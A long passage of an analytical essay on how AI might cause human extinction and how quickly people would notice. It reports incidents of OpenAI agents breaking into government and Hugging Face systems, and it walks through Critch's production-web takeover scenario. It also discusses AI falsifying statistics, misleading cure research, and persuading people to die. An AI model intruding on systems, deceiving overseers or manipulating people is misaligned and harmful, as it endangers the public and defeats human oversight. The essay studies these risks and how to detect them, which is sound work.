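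Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact "relatively minor", but they set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. The government also wants to know why its own systems missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised at the inquiry on 6 October and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one.

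In both cases the answer came from the developer's own records. Hugging Face could tell that an AI had attacked it, but not whether the attacker was using a commercial model or one that anyone can download. If somebody had run a downloaded model on private computers and kept no logs, or if OpenAI had stayed silent, investigators might still not have an answer.

Searching for other incidents takes a lot of work. OpenAI is checking tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the company has about 50 petabytes of data to search, expects this to take months, and has so far notified more than 100 organisations. Live monitoring is much faster. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real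 time during training, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours.

Delays of 10 and 84 days are much shorter than the decades scientists took over lead and ozone. But a computer intrusion leaves a dated record on at least one machine, whereas investigators of a slow harm to health or the environment might not know which machine or which year to examine. Neither intrusion hurt anyone, but widespread deaths would draw many more investigators, who would also have more places to search.

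### If AI runs the laboratories, statistics and news

Each of the older delays ended because somebody could check the facts without relying on those who had caused the harm. Lenz could question mothers himself, and a newspaper could print what he suspected. Patterson ran his own laboratory. The British scientists in Antarctica had an instrument that didn't depend on NASA's software. People might lose these independent checks if AI systems did all of this work and one of them was causing the harm or shared the faults of the system causing it.

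Investigators already rely on AI for part of the work. OpenAI is using its own models to help review its agents' past activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the July intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. People could hardly search records on this scale without such tools. But a model that reviews a similar model may have the same blind spots, and a human can check only a small sample of its conclusions.

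Investigations can also stall when they depend on another company's AI. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use a freely available model that it could run on its own computers. It had that option because several developers make capable models. Investigators would not have it if one system did nearly all scientific and official work.

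False statistics could hide a small decline in births or rise in deaths more easily than a large one. A midwife who attends 100 births a year would not notice a 1% fall, so an AI that controlled the national figures might conceal one for a long time. But she would notice if she had half as many patients, teachers would notice emptier classrooms a few years later, and families would know when their relatives died. Ordinary people would eventually notice a decline large enough to threaten extinction even if every published figure were false, though by then they might have lost years in which to look for the cause.

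The cause is much easier to conceal than the harm itself, because people can't see a chemical in their blood or a change in the upper atmosphere. Kehoe's industry-funded work helped delay action on lead for decades, even though other scientists were free to contradict him and some eventually did. An AI that controlled every laboratory could prevent such a challenge, but no AI has that much control today. As long as there are laboratories outside its control, an AI would have to deceive or stop all of them.

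People could run some checks themselves at modest cost. Suppose auditors visited randomly chosen hospitals where a total of 10,000 births were expected in a month, a thirtieth of the total in the earlier example. Chance variation would be about 100 births. If births had fallen by 10% and the official figures didn't show it, the auditors would count about 9,000 and know that the figures were wrong. To look for a cause, scientists would need instruments they could read and repair themselves, and samples from before the harm began, like the old ice Patterson used.

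## Making the environment unfit for people

People need breathable air, fresh water, farmland and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. Machines can do without most of these, so an economy run by machines might destroy such conditions through its normal operation. In most published scenarios of this kind, the damage is an unintended side effect, though RAND studied deliberate heating of the planet.

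### Critch's production web

Four years before his taxonomy with Tsimerman, Critch published a longer story about automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He calls the network these companies form a "production web". It develops in steps:

- Software firms sell "management assistants" that study a company's cash flow and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
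- Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they can agree deals faster. Together with robot manufacturers, they can build almost anything without outside help.
- One company develops a version that writes software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots replace the human workers at most of the companies in the network, who leave with generous retirement packages.
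- The companies sell people plentiful goods at very low prices. They find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves government auditors without payment records to follow.
- Company directors can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. The courts can't help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing very well.
- People eventually become certain that the companies' goals endanger them. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and necessary for people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
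- Farmland, drinking water, oxygen and other things that people need and machines don't gradually run out.

Unlike the farmland story, this one doesn't need any country to grant robots legal rights, because companies can already own property and sign contracts. People also have little reason to object early on, since their lives improve for years.

Critch gives three versions of the story to show that the outcome depends little on the details. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, while stricter countries either follow or lose influence. A government that wanted to shut the companies down would have to fight a civil war against them and everyone who depended on them.

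He calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who leads. Competition could push companies towards full automation in the same way, so correcting or closing any one company would achieve little.

The last step is the least physically plausible, at least if it means using up the oxygen. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses some 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the oxygen would last about 30,000 years, and the fuel would run out long before then. Drinking water is also hard to exhaust if there is spare power. Desalinating 50 litres of seawater a day for each of 8.2 billion people would take about 60 gigawatts, or 0.3% of the power humanity uses now. Farmland is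 much more vulnerable, because crops and pasture cover about a third of the world's land and no existing substitute could feed billions of people.

### Would companies ruin their own shareholders?

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the story. He agreed that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as much as it could. But he argued that the shareholders would want to receive the profits and stay alive. If food ran short, their company should work as hard to secure it as it had to build factories. Christiano couldn't see which decision, by which company, would leave the owners with nothing. He also asked why an automated chief executive that served its board wouldn't explain the danger and ask the board to help avert it.

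Critch answered that the companies would fail to reach an agreement. At first, each board meets regularly with its AI chief executive and corrects its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act with fewer of them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the directors want, but they tell it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind.

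Critch also objected to calling an AI either "aligned" or "misaligned", since alignment comes in degrees and a tiny flaw can add up. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, but this calculation assumes that a single bad decision would ruin a company. A company that got 1 decision in 10,000 wrong would make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions, and it could survive them if somebody corrected the worst ones. His argument therefore depends on the boards having given up their power to correct mistakes.

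Christiano was not persuaded. He replied that an AI that keeps its owners content while drifting further from what they want is a standard example of misalignment, so the solution is to build AI that doesn't do this.

They also disagreed about how much a company would lose to competitors by caring about people. Critch feared that organisations with no aim except growth would outcompete those that spent some of their income on human welfare. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He estimated that if most owners reinvested 99% of their income and one reinvested only 95%, that owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is only about a third. Keeping people alive would also take a small share of a large economy's resources. Food supplies 8.2 billion people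 with about 0.8 terawatts, which is 4% of the power humanity uses today and would be 0.04% of the power used by an economy 100 times larger.

Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussion, pointed out that a few large powers could stop the process. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing their own extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch was less confident. In 2021, without calculating either figure, he estimated a chance of at least 10% that competing cultures would give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and a chance of no more than about 3% that a single AI would take over.

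Christiano's argument about the final stage is more convincing. Critch explains how boards might lose control of their companies, but not why the companies would let their owners starve unless the AI was misaligned. The story still deserves attention because many researchers expect misalignment to be hard to prevent, and competition would encourage companies to use flawed systems before anyone had fixed them. Misalignment also affects how likely people are to notice. People would hear of the danger in time to act if the systems told their owners the truth, but if the systems said what their owners wanted to hear, cheap goods and good company reports could hide the loss of control for years.

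### What machines need and what living things need

Another argument that AI could cause extinction doesn't depend on companies or profits. Its proponents call it "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material something is made of. Because parts wear out, they argue, an AI that had to maintain itself without people would need to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories to make replacements. Some parts and programs would happen to change their surroundings in ways that led to more copies of them being made, and these would become more common. Over time, they argue, this selection would reshape the planet to suit machines, even if no AI planned it.

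Human bodies depend on continuous chemical reactions that work only near room temperature, while computer hardware is chemically stable and tolerates a much wider range of conditions. The argument's proponents conclude that a planet shaped to suit hardware would become uninhabitable for people. They also doubt that safeguards would help, because inspectors would remove only the harmful variants they could detect, leaving the others to spread. By one estimate, worldwide ecological collapse would occur in less than 500 years.

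Machines and people have some different needs. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, for example, so a machine economy might do better without either. But the needs of existing hardware overlap with ours more than the argument implies. Hot chips fail sooner, so operators spend a lot of money keeping data centres at temperatures people would find comfortable. Chip factories also use huge quantities of very pure water. Machines with different needs might also move to deserts or into space, where they would have less reason to disturb people.

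The argument's account of selection is also weaker than it looks. Selection needs variation that passes from one generation to the next, but manufacturers try to make every chip of a given design identical, and software can check whether a copy matches the original. Proponents cite standardisation as a reason the process would be fast. Standardisation would help a successful variant spread, but it would also make new variants rarer. Proponents have identified a pressure that could matter over centuries if nobody maintained human control. Some claim that this pressure must lead to extinction, but they haven't shown that it must.

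### A shaded Sun and a built-over Earth

If an AI took over the Earth and then moved its work into space, Turchin and Denkenberger expect that it would leave something behind to stop people from building a rival AI or space weapons. At first this might not look like a catastrophe, because people could go on living much as they do now. The danger would come later if the AI's energy collectors around the Sun began to shade the Earth. If people attacked the collectors, the AI would stop ignoring them and probably sterilise the planet.

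Satellites have measured the Sun's output since 1978, precisely enough to track its variation of about 0.1% over the eleven-year solar cycle, so a 1% loss would be obvious at once. That loss would reduce the heat the Earth absorbs by about 2.4 watts per square metre, enough to cool the climate noticeably but far too little to kill everyone. In many climate models, ice covers the whole planet only when sunlight falls by about a tenth. Unless the AI installed the collectors very quickly, people would have a long time to observe the dimming, though they might have no way to reach the collectors.

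An AI that still needed the Earth could do damage sooner. It might use the surface to launch its first equipment into space, destroying habitats and polluting the air, or cover the land with solar panels. It might also dismantle the planet for materials, since Earth has about half the mass of all the rocky planets combined and contains concentrated deposits of elements that are hard to find in asteroids. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is less likely to kill people for the matter in their bodies than earlier writers thought, because it could have many reasons to keep them alive. Preserving their way of life would require the AI to give up more than keeping them alive would, since it might have to leave the whole planet alone.

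They also write that capitalism could in some sense pay people to build an economic system that excludes them, but that competition law and welfare states now hold it back. Critch's companies get around competition law by keeping prices low, and welfare states would last only as long as governments could tax the companies.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power, or about 0.04 watts for each of the 510 trillion square metres of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre, so waste heat would match it only if power use rose 100-fold.

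How soon that could happen depends on how fast power use grows. A hundredfold increase would take about 156 years at 3% a year (ln(100) ÷ ln(1.03)), or about 6.6 years if power use doubled every year (log₂(100)).

| Power use | Waste heat per square metre | Time to reach it at 3% growth | Time to reach it if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts (today) | 0.04 watts | – | – |
| 200 terawatts | 0.4 watts | 78 years | 3.3 years |
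| 2,000 terawatts | 4 watts | 156 years | 6.6 years |
| 20,000 terawatts | 40 watts | 234 years | 10 years |

Even 2,000 terawatts would not make the Earth uninhabitable. It would heat the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide, which scientists expect to cause about 3°C of warming eventually. That would do great harm but leave most of the planet fit to live in. At 20,000 terawatts, the warming would be about 30°C if it rose in proportion, which is uncertain because climate models are much less reliable that far from present conditions. Warming on that scale would make summers deadly across most of the land where people now live, although the polar coasts might still be bearable.

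If power use grew by 3% a year, people would have almost 80 years between waste heat roughly matching the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide and reaching ten times that level. If power use doubled every year, they would have a little over three years. The oceans take decades to warm fully, so at the faster rate, much of the warming caused by the machines might not show up on thermometers until later.

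World energy use has never come close to doubling in a year. In recent decades it has grown by about 2% a year. To keep doubling annually, a machine economy would have to build and connect as much power capacity each year as it already had. Robots that could build more robots and power stations could conceivably do this for a while, but they would have a reason to stop, because heat makes computers less efficient and harder to cool.

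The effect on people also depends on the source of the energy. Solar panels add little heat, because most of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land. A square metre of ground receives about 185 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, and a panel that converts a fifth of it produces 37 watts. Generating 2,000 terawatts that way would take about 54 million square kilometres, more than a third of all land and slightly more than the area of all the world's farms and pasture. A solar-powered machine economy could therefore starve people long before it overheated them. One that ran on nuclear power, or on energy beamed down from space, would need much less land and could heat the planet more. If a machine economy burned fossil fuels, the carbon dioxide would warm the planet far more than the heat from burning them.

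### RAND's case for deliberate heating

The RAND researchers concluded that an AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that people would look for new places to live, at the poles if necessary. Each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration also adds roughly the same amount of warming, so reaching 40 watts per square metre would take about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the starting concentration. There isn't nearly enough fossil fuel for that.

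Vermeer and his colleagues could not rule out much stronger artificial warming. Some gases that industry can make in large quantities trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. They calculated that enough of these gases would leave no part of the Earth cool enough for people. They called this a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, according to The Sociable.

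The finding is mainly about the climate and much less about AI, because a government or any other organisation with enough factories could in principle do the same thing.

RAND argues that nobody could heat the planet this much by accident, because whoever did it would have to hide it from human observers, which implies intent. But secrecy is necessary only if the observers could stop it. In Critch's story, people know what the companies are doing but have lost the power to interfere, so the companies could release harmful gases as a by-product without concealing them. RAND's argument is sound as long as governments can still close a factory, as they can now.

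### What monitoring would pick up

Scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. International networks of stations now track dozens of other gases, some at concentrations of a few parts per trillion. Satellites photograph farmland and measure the sunlight reaching the Earth and the heat leaving it. Thousands of floats record ocean temperatures.

In 2018 researchers led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of a banned ozone-depleting gas had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. The next year another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. By then emissions were falling again. Observers took about six years to notice a modest treaty breach and publish its rough location. RAND's scenario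 would involve far more gas, so it would be much easier to detect.

Other changes would leave clear evidence too. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere, the layer above it. Waste heat would warm the lower atmosphere without the same cooling, so scientists could tell the two apart once the effect was large enough. They could also add up the output of power stations, since a power supply 100 times today's would be very hard to hide.

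People might still misread the early stages, because the world is already warming and they could mistake a little extra heat for ordinary climate change until researchers compared temperatures with emissions. Better instruments would probably make this confusion much shorter than the half century it took to discover the damage to the ozone layer. An AI that controlled the measurements could prolong it, but could not hide failed harvests from farmers. A ruined environment is among the hardest possible causes of human extinction to overlook.

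### Why noticing may not be enough

Climate change shows that people can measure a harm, agree on its cause and still fail to stop it. Governments signed a treaty on it in 1992, but carbon dioxide has kept rising, from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to more than 425 today. Nearly every country depends on fossil fuels, and each would bear the cost of giving them up while sharing the benefit with everyone else. Governments did far better with ozone-depleting gases, because relatively few companies made them and industry found substitutes. If a machine economy supplied everyone's food and power, stopping the harm it caused would be much more like giving up fossil fuels than replacing those gases.

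As with the ozone layer, some damage would continue after its cause had stopped. If a heat-trapping gas stayed in the air for centuries, governments might try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. Offsetting extinction-level warming would take an effort many times larger, sustained for centuries. Waste heat is easier to deal with in this respect because machines stop producing it when they are turned off.

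That assumes somebody could switch the machines off. In the production web, the decisive change happens when people can no longer feed themselves without the companies, while shops are full and the air is still clean. Instruments that measure gases and temperatures would show nothing unusual at that point. Officials would have to look for the change in other ways, such as by estimating how long a country could manage if the automated companies stopped work. World cereal stocks are about 30% of a year's consumption, or less than four months' supply. If people could not get farms, mills and transport running again by themselves in that time, a government that ordered the companies to stop would cause a famine.

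## Loss of fertility through food, everyday products or radiation

The novelist Stanisław Lem's *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a non-fiction book about the future of technology, describes a machine that lowers human fertility although neither it nor its makers intend any harm. Turchin and Denkenberger retell the passage as a warning about an "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. People ask the oracle to stop population growth. It searches for the best way to reach that goal and recommends a certain toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each looks harmless, but together they activate two genes that are dangerous only in combination.

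### Lem's economic regulator

Lem's own version, which differs from the retelling, appears in *Summa Technologiae* under the heading "The Dangers of Electrocracy". Lem imagines a machine called the Black Box that manages a country's economy and has to keep living standards high and unemployment low. Nobody tells it to limit the population, but it treats population growth as a disturbance to correct because it forecasts that living standards will start to fall at the current birth rate.

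Its first plan is to lower fertility secretly, but the machine has to publish every change it intends to make, and a board of human advisers blocks the plan. The machine then tries indirect methods, such as encouraging late marriage and rewarding small families. Eventually it notices that population growth is lower when people use a new medicine against tooth decay, and it tells the board. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility. The medicine alters one gene and a popular hair-loss remedy alters another, and fertility falls only when both genes are altered. The tests miss this because the animals haven't been given the hair-loss remedy.

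The machine has found a statistical link and used it. It has no information about genes, so it is not concealing anything. Lem writes that it is no "electronic Satan". In *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Brown (2026) quotes another passage from the book, in which Lem dismisses a revolt of thinking machines as a myth but expects dangers that people cannot yet imagine.

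The story illustrates a badly set goal well, but population growth only slows in it, and Lem never suggests that humanity dies out. A machine built to keep an economy steady would have a reason to stop long before extinction, because losing workers and customers would destabilize the economy. A goal such as maximizing income per person would be more dangerous, because a few thousand people served by robots might satisfy it very well.

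The genetics would limit the damage too. Lem calls both genes recessive, which means that each affects only people who inherit an altered copy from both parents. If half of all copies of both genes were altered and people paired at random, about 6% of people would have two altered copies of each gene (0.5 to the power of 4). To affect all but 1 person in 10,000, more than 99.99% of the copies would have to be altered. Natural selection would also tend to make the altered copies less common, because people with the harmful combination would have fewer children.

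Lem was right that tests of single products can miss a harmful combination. In 2020 Zhanyun Wang and colleagues counted more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use worldwide. That makes about 61 billion possible pairs, far too many to test, but researchers could start from the infertile couples instead. If two products caused sterility only together, nearly all the affected people would have used both, while people who used only one would have children as usual. Even if each product independently reached 90% of humanity, 19% of people, or about 1.6 billion, would not have used both.

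### Pesticide workers who noticed for themselves

In 1977 several men at a pesticide factory in California confided to one another over lunch that they were worried about not having children. Their wives had already seen doctors, and the men had begun to suspect that the problem was theirs. Their union arranged sperm counts for seven of them, and every result was zero or extremely low. Eula Bingham, who was the American official responsible for workplace safety at the time, tells the story with Monforton in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a history published by the European Environment Agency.

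Whorton, Krauss and colleagues (1977), in *Infertility in Male Pesticide Workers*, then examined all 39 employees in the division. Of the 25 men who had not had a vasectomy, 14 had few sperm or none. The long-serving men were the worst affected and recent arrivals had normal counts, which suggested that something at work was the cause. The men had normal testosterone and no loss of sex drive, so they had little to warn them except the lack of children, which they had increasingly noticed over several years. A federal investigation, NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation Determination* (1978), also linked the abnormal sperm counts to the pesticide.

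Two manufacturers already knew by 1958, from experiments on rats, that the pesticide damaged the testes, and industry scientists published such results in 1961. The label didn't mention this, and nobody monitored the health of the people who made or sprayed the pesticide. American researchers rarely studied the fertility of male workers before the Californian case, according to *Male Occupational Reproductive Hazards* (Whorton, 1982).

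The government acted quickly once it had the sperm counts. The union asked for strict limits on 23 August 1977, and officials issued emergency rules on 9 September. But manufacturers went on selling the pesticide abroad, and by the 1990s tens of thousands of plantation workers were alleging that it had harmed their fertility. Some workers at a factory in Israel recovered after their exposure ended, but others still hadn't 17 years later.

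The Californian workers could compare themselves with men elsewhere who were still becoming fathers. If infertility struck everywhere at once, no workplace would stand out, though birth registers would show the fall in births. The case also shows that chemical sterility tends to be incomplete. Whorton wrote in 1982 that no other single substance had come close to the pesticide's effects, yet half of the 106 workers examined at an Arkansas factory that made it did not have low or zero sperm counts.

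### A drug that harmed the next generation

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the 1940s to try to prevent miscarriage. A trial in Chicago found in 1953 that it didn't work, but many doctors continued to prescribe it. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. One patient's mother had suggested DES as a possible cause. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken it during pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group.

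The effect on fertility became clear later, when more of the daughters tried to have children. Robert Hoover and colleagues (2011) compared about 4,600 women whose mothers had taken DES with about 1,900 whose mothers had not. By the age of 45, 33% of the exposed women had experienced infertility, compared with 15.5% of the unexposed women. The cancer affected only about 1 exposed daughter in 1,000, but it was so unusual that a few cases in one city were enough to reveal the cause. Infertility has many other causes, so without the cancer, researchers might have taken much longer to link it to DES.

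A delayed harm of this kind is the most worrying version of the fertility pathway. If something began to sterilise every child in the world before birth, birth totals would look normal for about 15 years. Births to teenagers would then start to disappear, and people would notice, because girls aged 15 to 19 have about 12 million babies a year in poorer countries alone. Everyone affected would have been born after roughly the same date, which would strongly suggest that the damage happened before birth.

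People would still have time to respond. Twenty years after the harm began, women over 20 would be unaffected, and the youngest of them would have about 25 years of fertility left. The effects of DES were much less noticeable because it reached a minority of pregnancies and left most of the daughters able to have children. A harm that mild would be easier to miss but could not end humanity by itself.

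### The dispute over falling sperm counts

Some researchers think male fertility is already falling worldwide. *Male Infertility and Its Causes in Human*, a review, cites a 1992 report by Carlsen and colleagues that sperm counts had fallen markedly over the previous 50 years. In 2017 and 2022, Hagai Levine, an epidemiologist in Jerusalem, and his colleagues published much larger meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Sonia Cipriani and colleagues (2023) looked at more recent samples, and Scott Lundy and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic (2025) looked at men in the United States.

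| Analysis | Samples | Average sperm concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsen and colleagues, 1992 | About 15,000 men, over some 50 years | Fell from 113 to 66 million per millilitre |
| Levine and colleagues, 2017 | About 43,000 men, 1973–2011 | Fell by 52% in Western countries, with no clear trend elsewhere |
| Levine and colleagues, 2022 | About 57,000 men, 1973–2018 | Fell by 52% worldwide, from 101 to 49 million per millilitre |
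| Cipriani and colleagues, 2023 | Samples from 1993–2018 | No significant worldwide trend, but a fall in Scandinavia |
| Lundy and colleagues, 2025 | Nearly 12,000 American men, over about five decades | Little change among fertile men |

Critics doubt that the older measurements are reliable enough to show a trend. Technicians traditionally count sperm by eye under a microscope, and the andrologist Allan Pacey has suggested that laboratories may have become better at it. Few men agree to give a sample, and those who do may not be typical. Levine and his colleagues adjusted for the counting method, the men's age and the time since they last ejaculated, but could not correct for unrecorded errors.

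Marion Boulicault and colleagues (2021) argued that even a real decline might not be a sign of worse health, because sperm counts may vary widely between places and periods without harm. They also argued that researchers had no good reason to treat Western men of the 1970s as the ideal. In the 1990s, Danish researchers studied 430 couples and found that the chance of conceiving rose with sperm concentration only up to about 40 million per millilitre. A fall in the average from 101 to 49 million could therefore make little difference to a typical man's fertility, though it would probably leave more men with counts low enough to make conception difficult.

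The newer studies haven't settled the matter. A study of nearly 7,000 men who applied to be donors at a Danish sperm bank between 2017 and 2022 found no consistent fall in sperm concentration, but the number of sperm that swam well fell after 2019. Lundy's finding is reassuring about American fathers, but a study of men who have already had children could miss a rise in infertility among other men. The case for a decline still seems reasonably strong for some Western countries and much weaker for the world as a whole.

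Forecasts of zero sperm are much less convincing. Shanna Swan, who worked on both of Levine's analyses, pointed out that the count would reach zero in about 2045 if the trend in the 2017 analysis continued in a straight line. Extending the 2022 averages in the same way gives about 2060. If the count instead kept falling by 2.6% a year, the rate Levine and his colleagues found after 2000, the average in 2060 would be about 16 million per millilitre. The World Health Organization uses that figure as a lower reference limit because about 5% of men whose partners conceive within a year have fewer. Many couples would take longer to conceive, and more would need treatment, but humanity would not be sterile.

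The dispute does show that researchers can disagree for more than 30 years about whether a gradual change in human biology has happened. Countries routinely register births, but none tests the sperm of all its men as routinely. Studies of how long couples take to conceive are a useful check, and one British study found that couples became slightly more fertile between 1961 and 1993. Researchers might remain uncertain about a small loss of fertility for decades, but not about one large enough to threaten the species.

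### Radiation

Radiation is most harmful to cells that divide often, including those that produce sperm, blood cells and the lining of the gut. If a whole population received enough radiation over a short time to make most people permanently sterile, many would suffer vomiting, infections and bleeding, and large numbers would die within weeks. Cancer patients can lose their fertility without becoming this ill because doctors aim the radiation at one part of the body.

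Weaker radiation exposure can reduce a man's sperm count without making him feel ill, but the count usually recovers. Exposure that continued for years would be harder to recognise from symptoms alone. However, to sterilise a population, radiation would have to stay far above natural levels wherever people lived, and instruments can detect it at levels much too low to harm anyone.

The Chernobyl accident shows how well those instruments work. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, a worker set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials soon concluded that the radioactive material had come from the Soviet Union, which admitted the accident that evening. An international network built to detect secret nuclear tests now has more than 70 stations that check the air for radioactive particles.

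It can be harder to establish who released radiation than to detect it. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected harmless amounts of a radioactive metal, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. An AI might similarly escape blame for a release, but people would know it had happened. The spacecraft exhaust in Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario would be at least as easy to detect.

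Survivors of the atomic bombs provide the best long-term evidence about fertility. Some heavily exposed men in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had low sperm counts afterwards, and many women temporarily stopped having periods. But William Blot and Hisao Sawada (1972) found no sign that radiation had reduced the women's later fertility. Another team reported in 2011 that women with higher exposure had reached menopause slightly earlier.

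These studies could include only survivors of the bombings, so they leave out the people who received the most radiation and died. They are also a poor guide to exposure that lasts for years, because most survivors were exposed only briefly. But they show that a population can suffer widespread radiation sickness and death and still have children afterwards.

### Reaching everyone

Loss of fertility would have to affect almost everyone to cause extinction, and no food, medicine or cosmetic reaches that many people. Diets differ between regions and households, people change what they buy, and factories that make the same product use different suppliers. Subsistence farmers eat much of what they grow, although most of them also buy some manufactured goods.

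Pollution can reach people who never buy the product that caused it. Lead from petrol did this, and scientists now find some long-lasting industrial chemicals in the blood of nearly everyone they test. But exposure and sensitivity vary greatly between people. A pollutant strong enough to sterilise the least exposed person would probably make the most exposed people seriously ill, which would help investigators find it.

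The people who stayed fertile would matter more with every generation. If their resistance was inherited, many of their children would have it too. Other people could copy them if the protection came from where they lived or what they ate. Investigators would have good reason to study communities that stayed fertile, because whatever those communities had avoided might be the cause.

### Frozen eggs, sperm and embryos

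Fertility clinics have created a large reserve of human reproductive cells, though not to protect the species. Nobody knows exactly how many embryos they store, but estimates for the United States alone reach about a million. If 250,000 embryos led to births, the number of people born would be 50 times the 5,000 that some extinction models use as a threshold.

Frozen sperm and embryos can also stay viable for decades. In July 2025 a boy was born in Ohio from an embryo that a clinic had frozen in 1994. Australian scientists have bred healthy lambs with ram semen frozen for 50 years. Eggs are more delicate, and clinics have frozen them in large numbers only since better methods spread in the 2000s.

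This reserve would be most useful against a harm that destroyed eggs or sperm but left women able to carry a pregnancy. It would be much less useful if the harm also damaged the womb, as DES did in some daughters of women who took it. Children born from the reserve would need protection, or the same cause could make them infertile. Staff would also have to keep the storage tanks supplied with liquid nitrogen. In March 2018, tanks failed at two American clinics on the same weekend, damaging thousands of eggs and embryos.

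Researchers may eventually be able to replace lost eggs and sperm. In 2016 a Japanese team turned skin cells from adult mice into eggs that produced healthy pups. In 2025 researchers in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells and fertilised some of them, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Even if all births stopped tomorrow, scientists would have 45 to 50 years to make such a treatment work. They seem quite likely to succeed with most of the world's medical research devoted to it.

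### If an AI misled the search for a cure

An AI trusted with medical research might delay that treatment or hide the cause it was meant to find. Lem's advisers made an honest mistake when they ran a sensible test on animals that had never used the second product. An AI could lead researchers into similar mistakes, either deliberately or through its own errors. It might blame stress or late marriage, or recommend an ineffective treatment. Each failed study would use up some of the years in which people could still have children.

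Couples would still know whether they had conceived, so researchers could test some explanations without any help from AI. Suppose they randomly chose half of 200 young couples to give up a suspected product. Normally about 85 in 100 couples conceive within a year. If 80 of the couples who gave it up conceived and only 5 of the others did, the difference would be large enough to implicate the product without computer analysis.

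That trial would work only if people recovered after the exposure ended. If the damage was permanent, researchers would have to protect people not yet affected. If the damage happened before birth, they would have to start with pregnant women and wait 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up. Only two or three such trials could run one after another in 45 or 50 years, so an AI that led researchers to the wrong product each time could use up nearly all the time available.

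Independent teams could reduce this danger by testing many explanations at once and using animals that breed quickly. Mice can have young when they are about ten weeks old, and in the 1970s researchers used them to show that exposure to DES before birth damaged the reproductive organs. Such an experiment takes months instead of decades. It would still miss a harm that affected only humans, or one that occurred only in combination with a second product the mice had not received.

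## Persuading people to kill themselves

People could die out even with healthy bodies and an intact environment if they lost the wish to live. Shminux, a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, considers this the most likely way for AI to cause human extinction. In the scenario described in *shminux's shortform*, people decide over years or decades that they don't want to go on, until humanity has "just kind of stopped", with no attack or visible takeover. Some die by suicide and others choose not to have children, all believing they reached the decision themselves.

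Thoughts of suicide are common and usually pass. Anyone who has them can call a crisis line for free, confidential support, on 988 in the United States and Canada or 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

According to shminux, people rarely feel manipulated when somebody changes their mind. After a book, a sermon or a talk with a friend, new beliefs can seem to come from a person's own reasoning. An AI might exploit this on purpose. Language models could also cause deaths unintentionally if they produced so many new ideas that a few happened to be deadly and spread. The point about persuasion is fair, but shminux's examples mostly involve beliefs that don't lead people to kill themselves. The large religions generally condemn suicide and encourage families, which partly explains their growth.

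### Replies on the forum

One forum member objected that human minds differ too much for an idea to kill everyone by accident, because an idea that devastated one group would leave others unaffected. Another member answered that an AI could prepare a separate message for each person and influence that person gradually over years.

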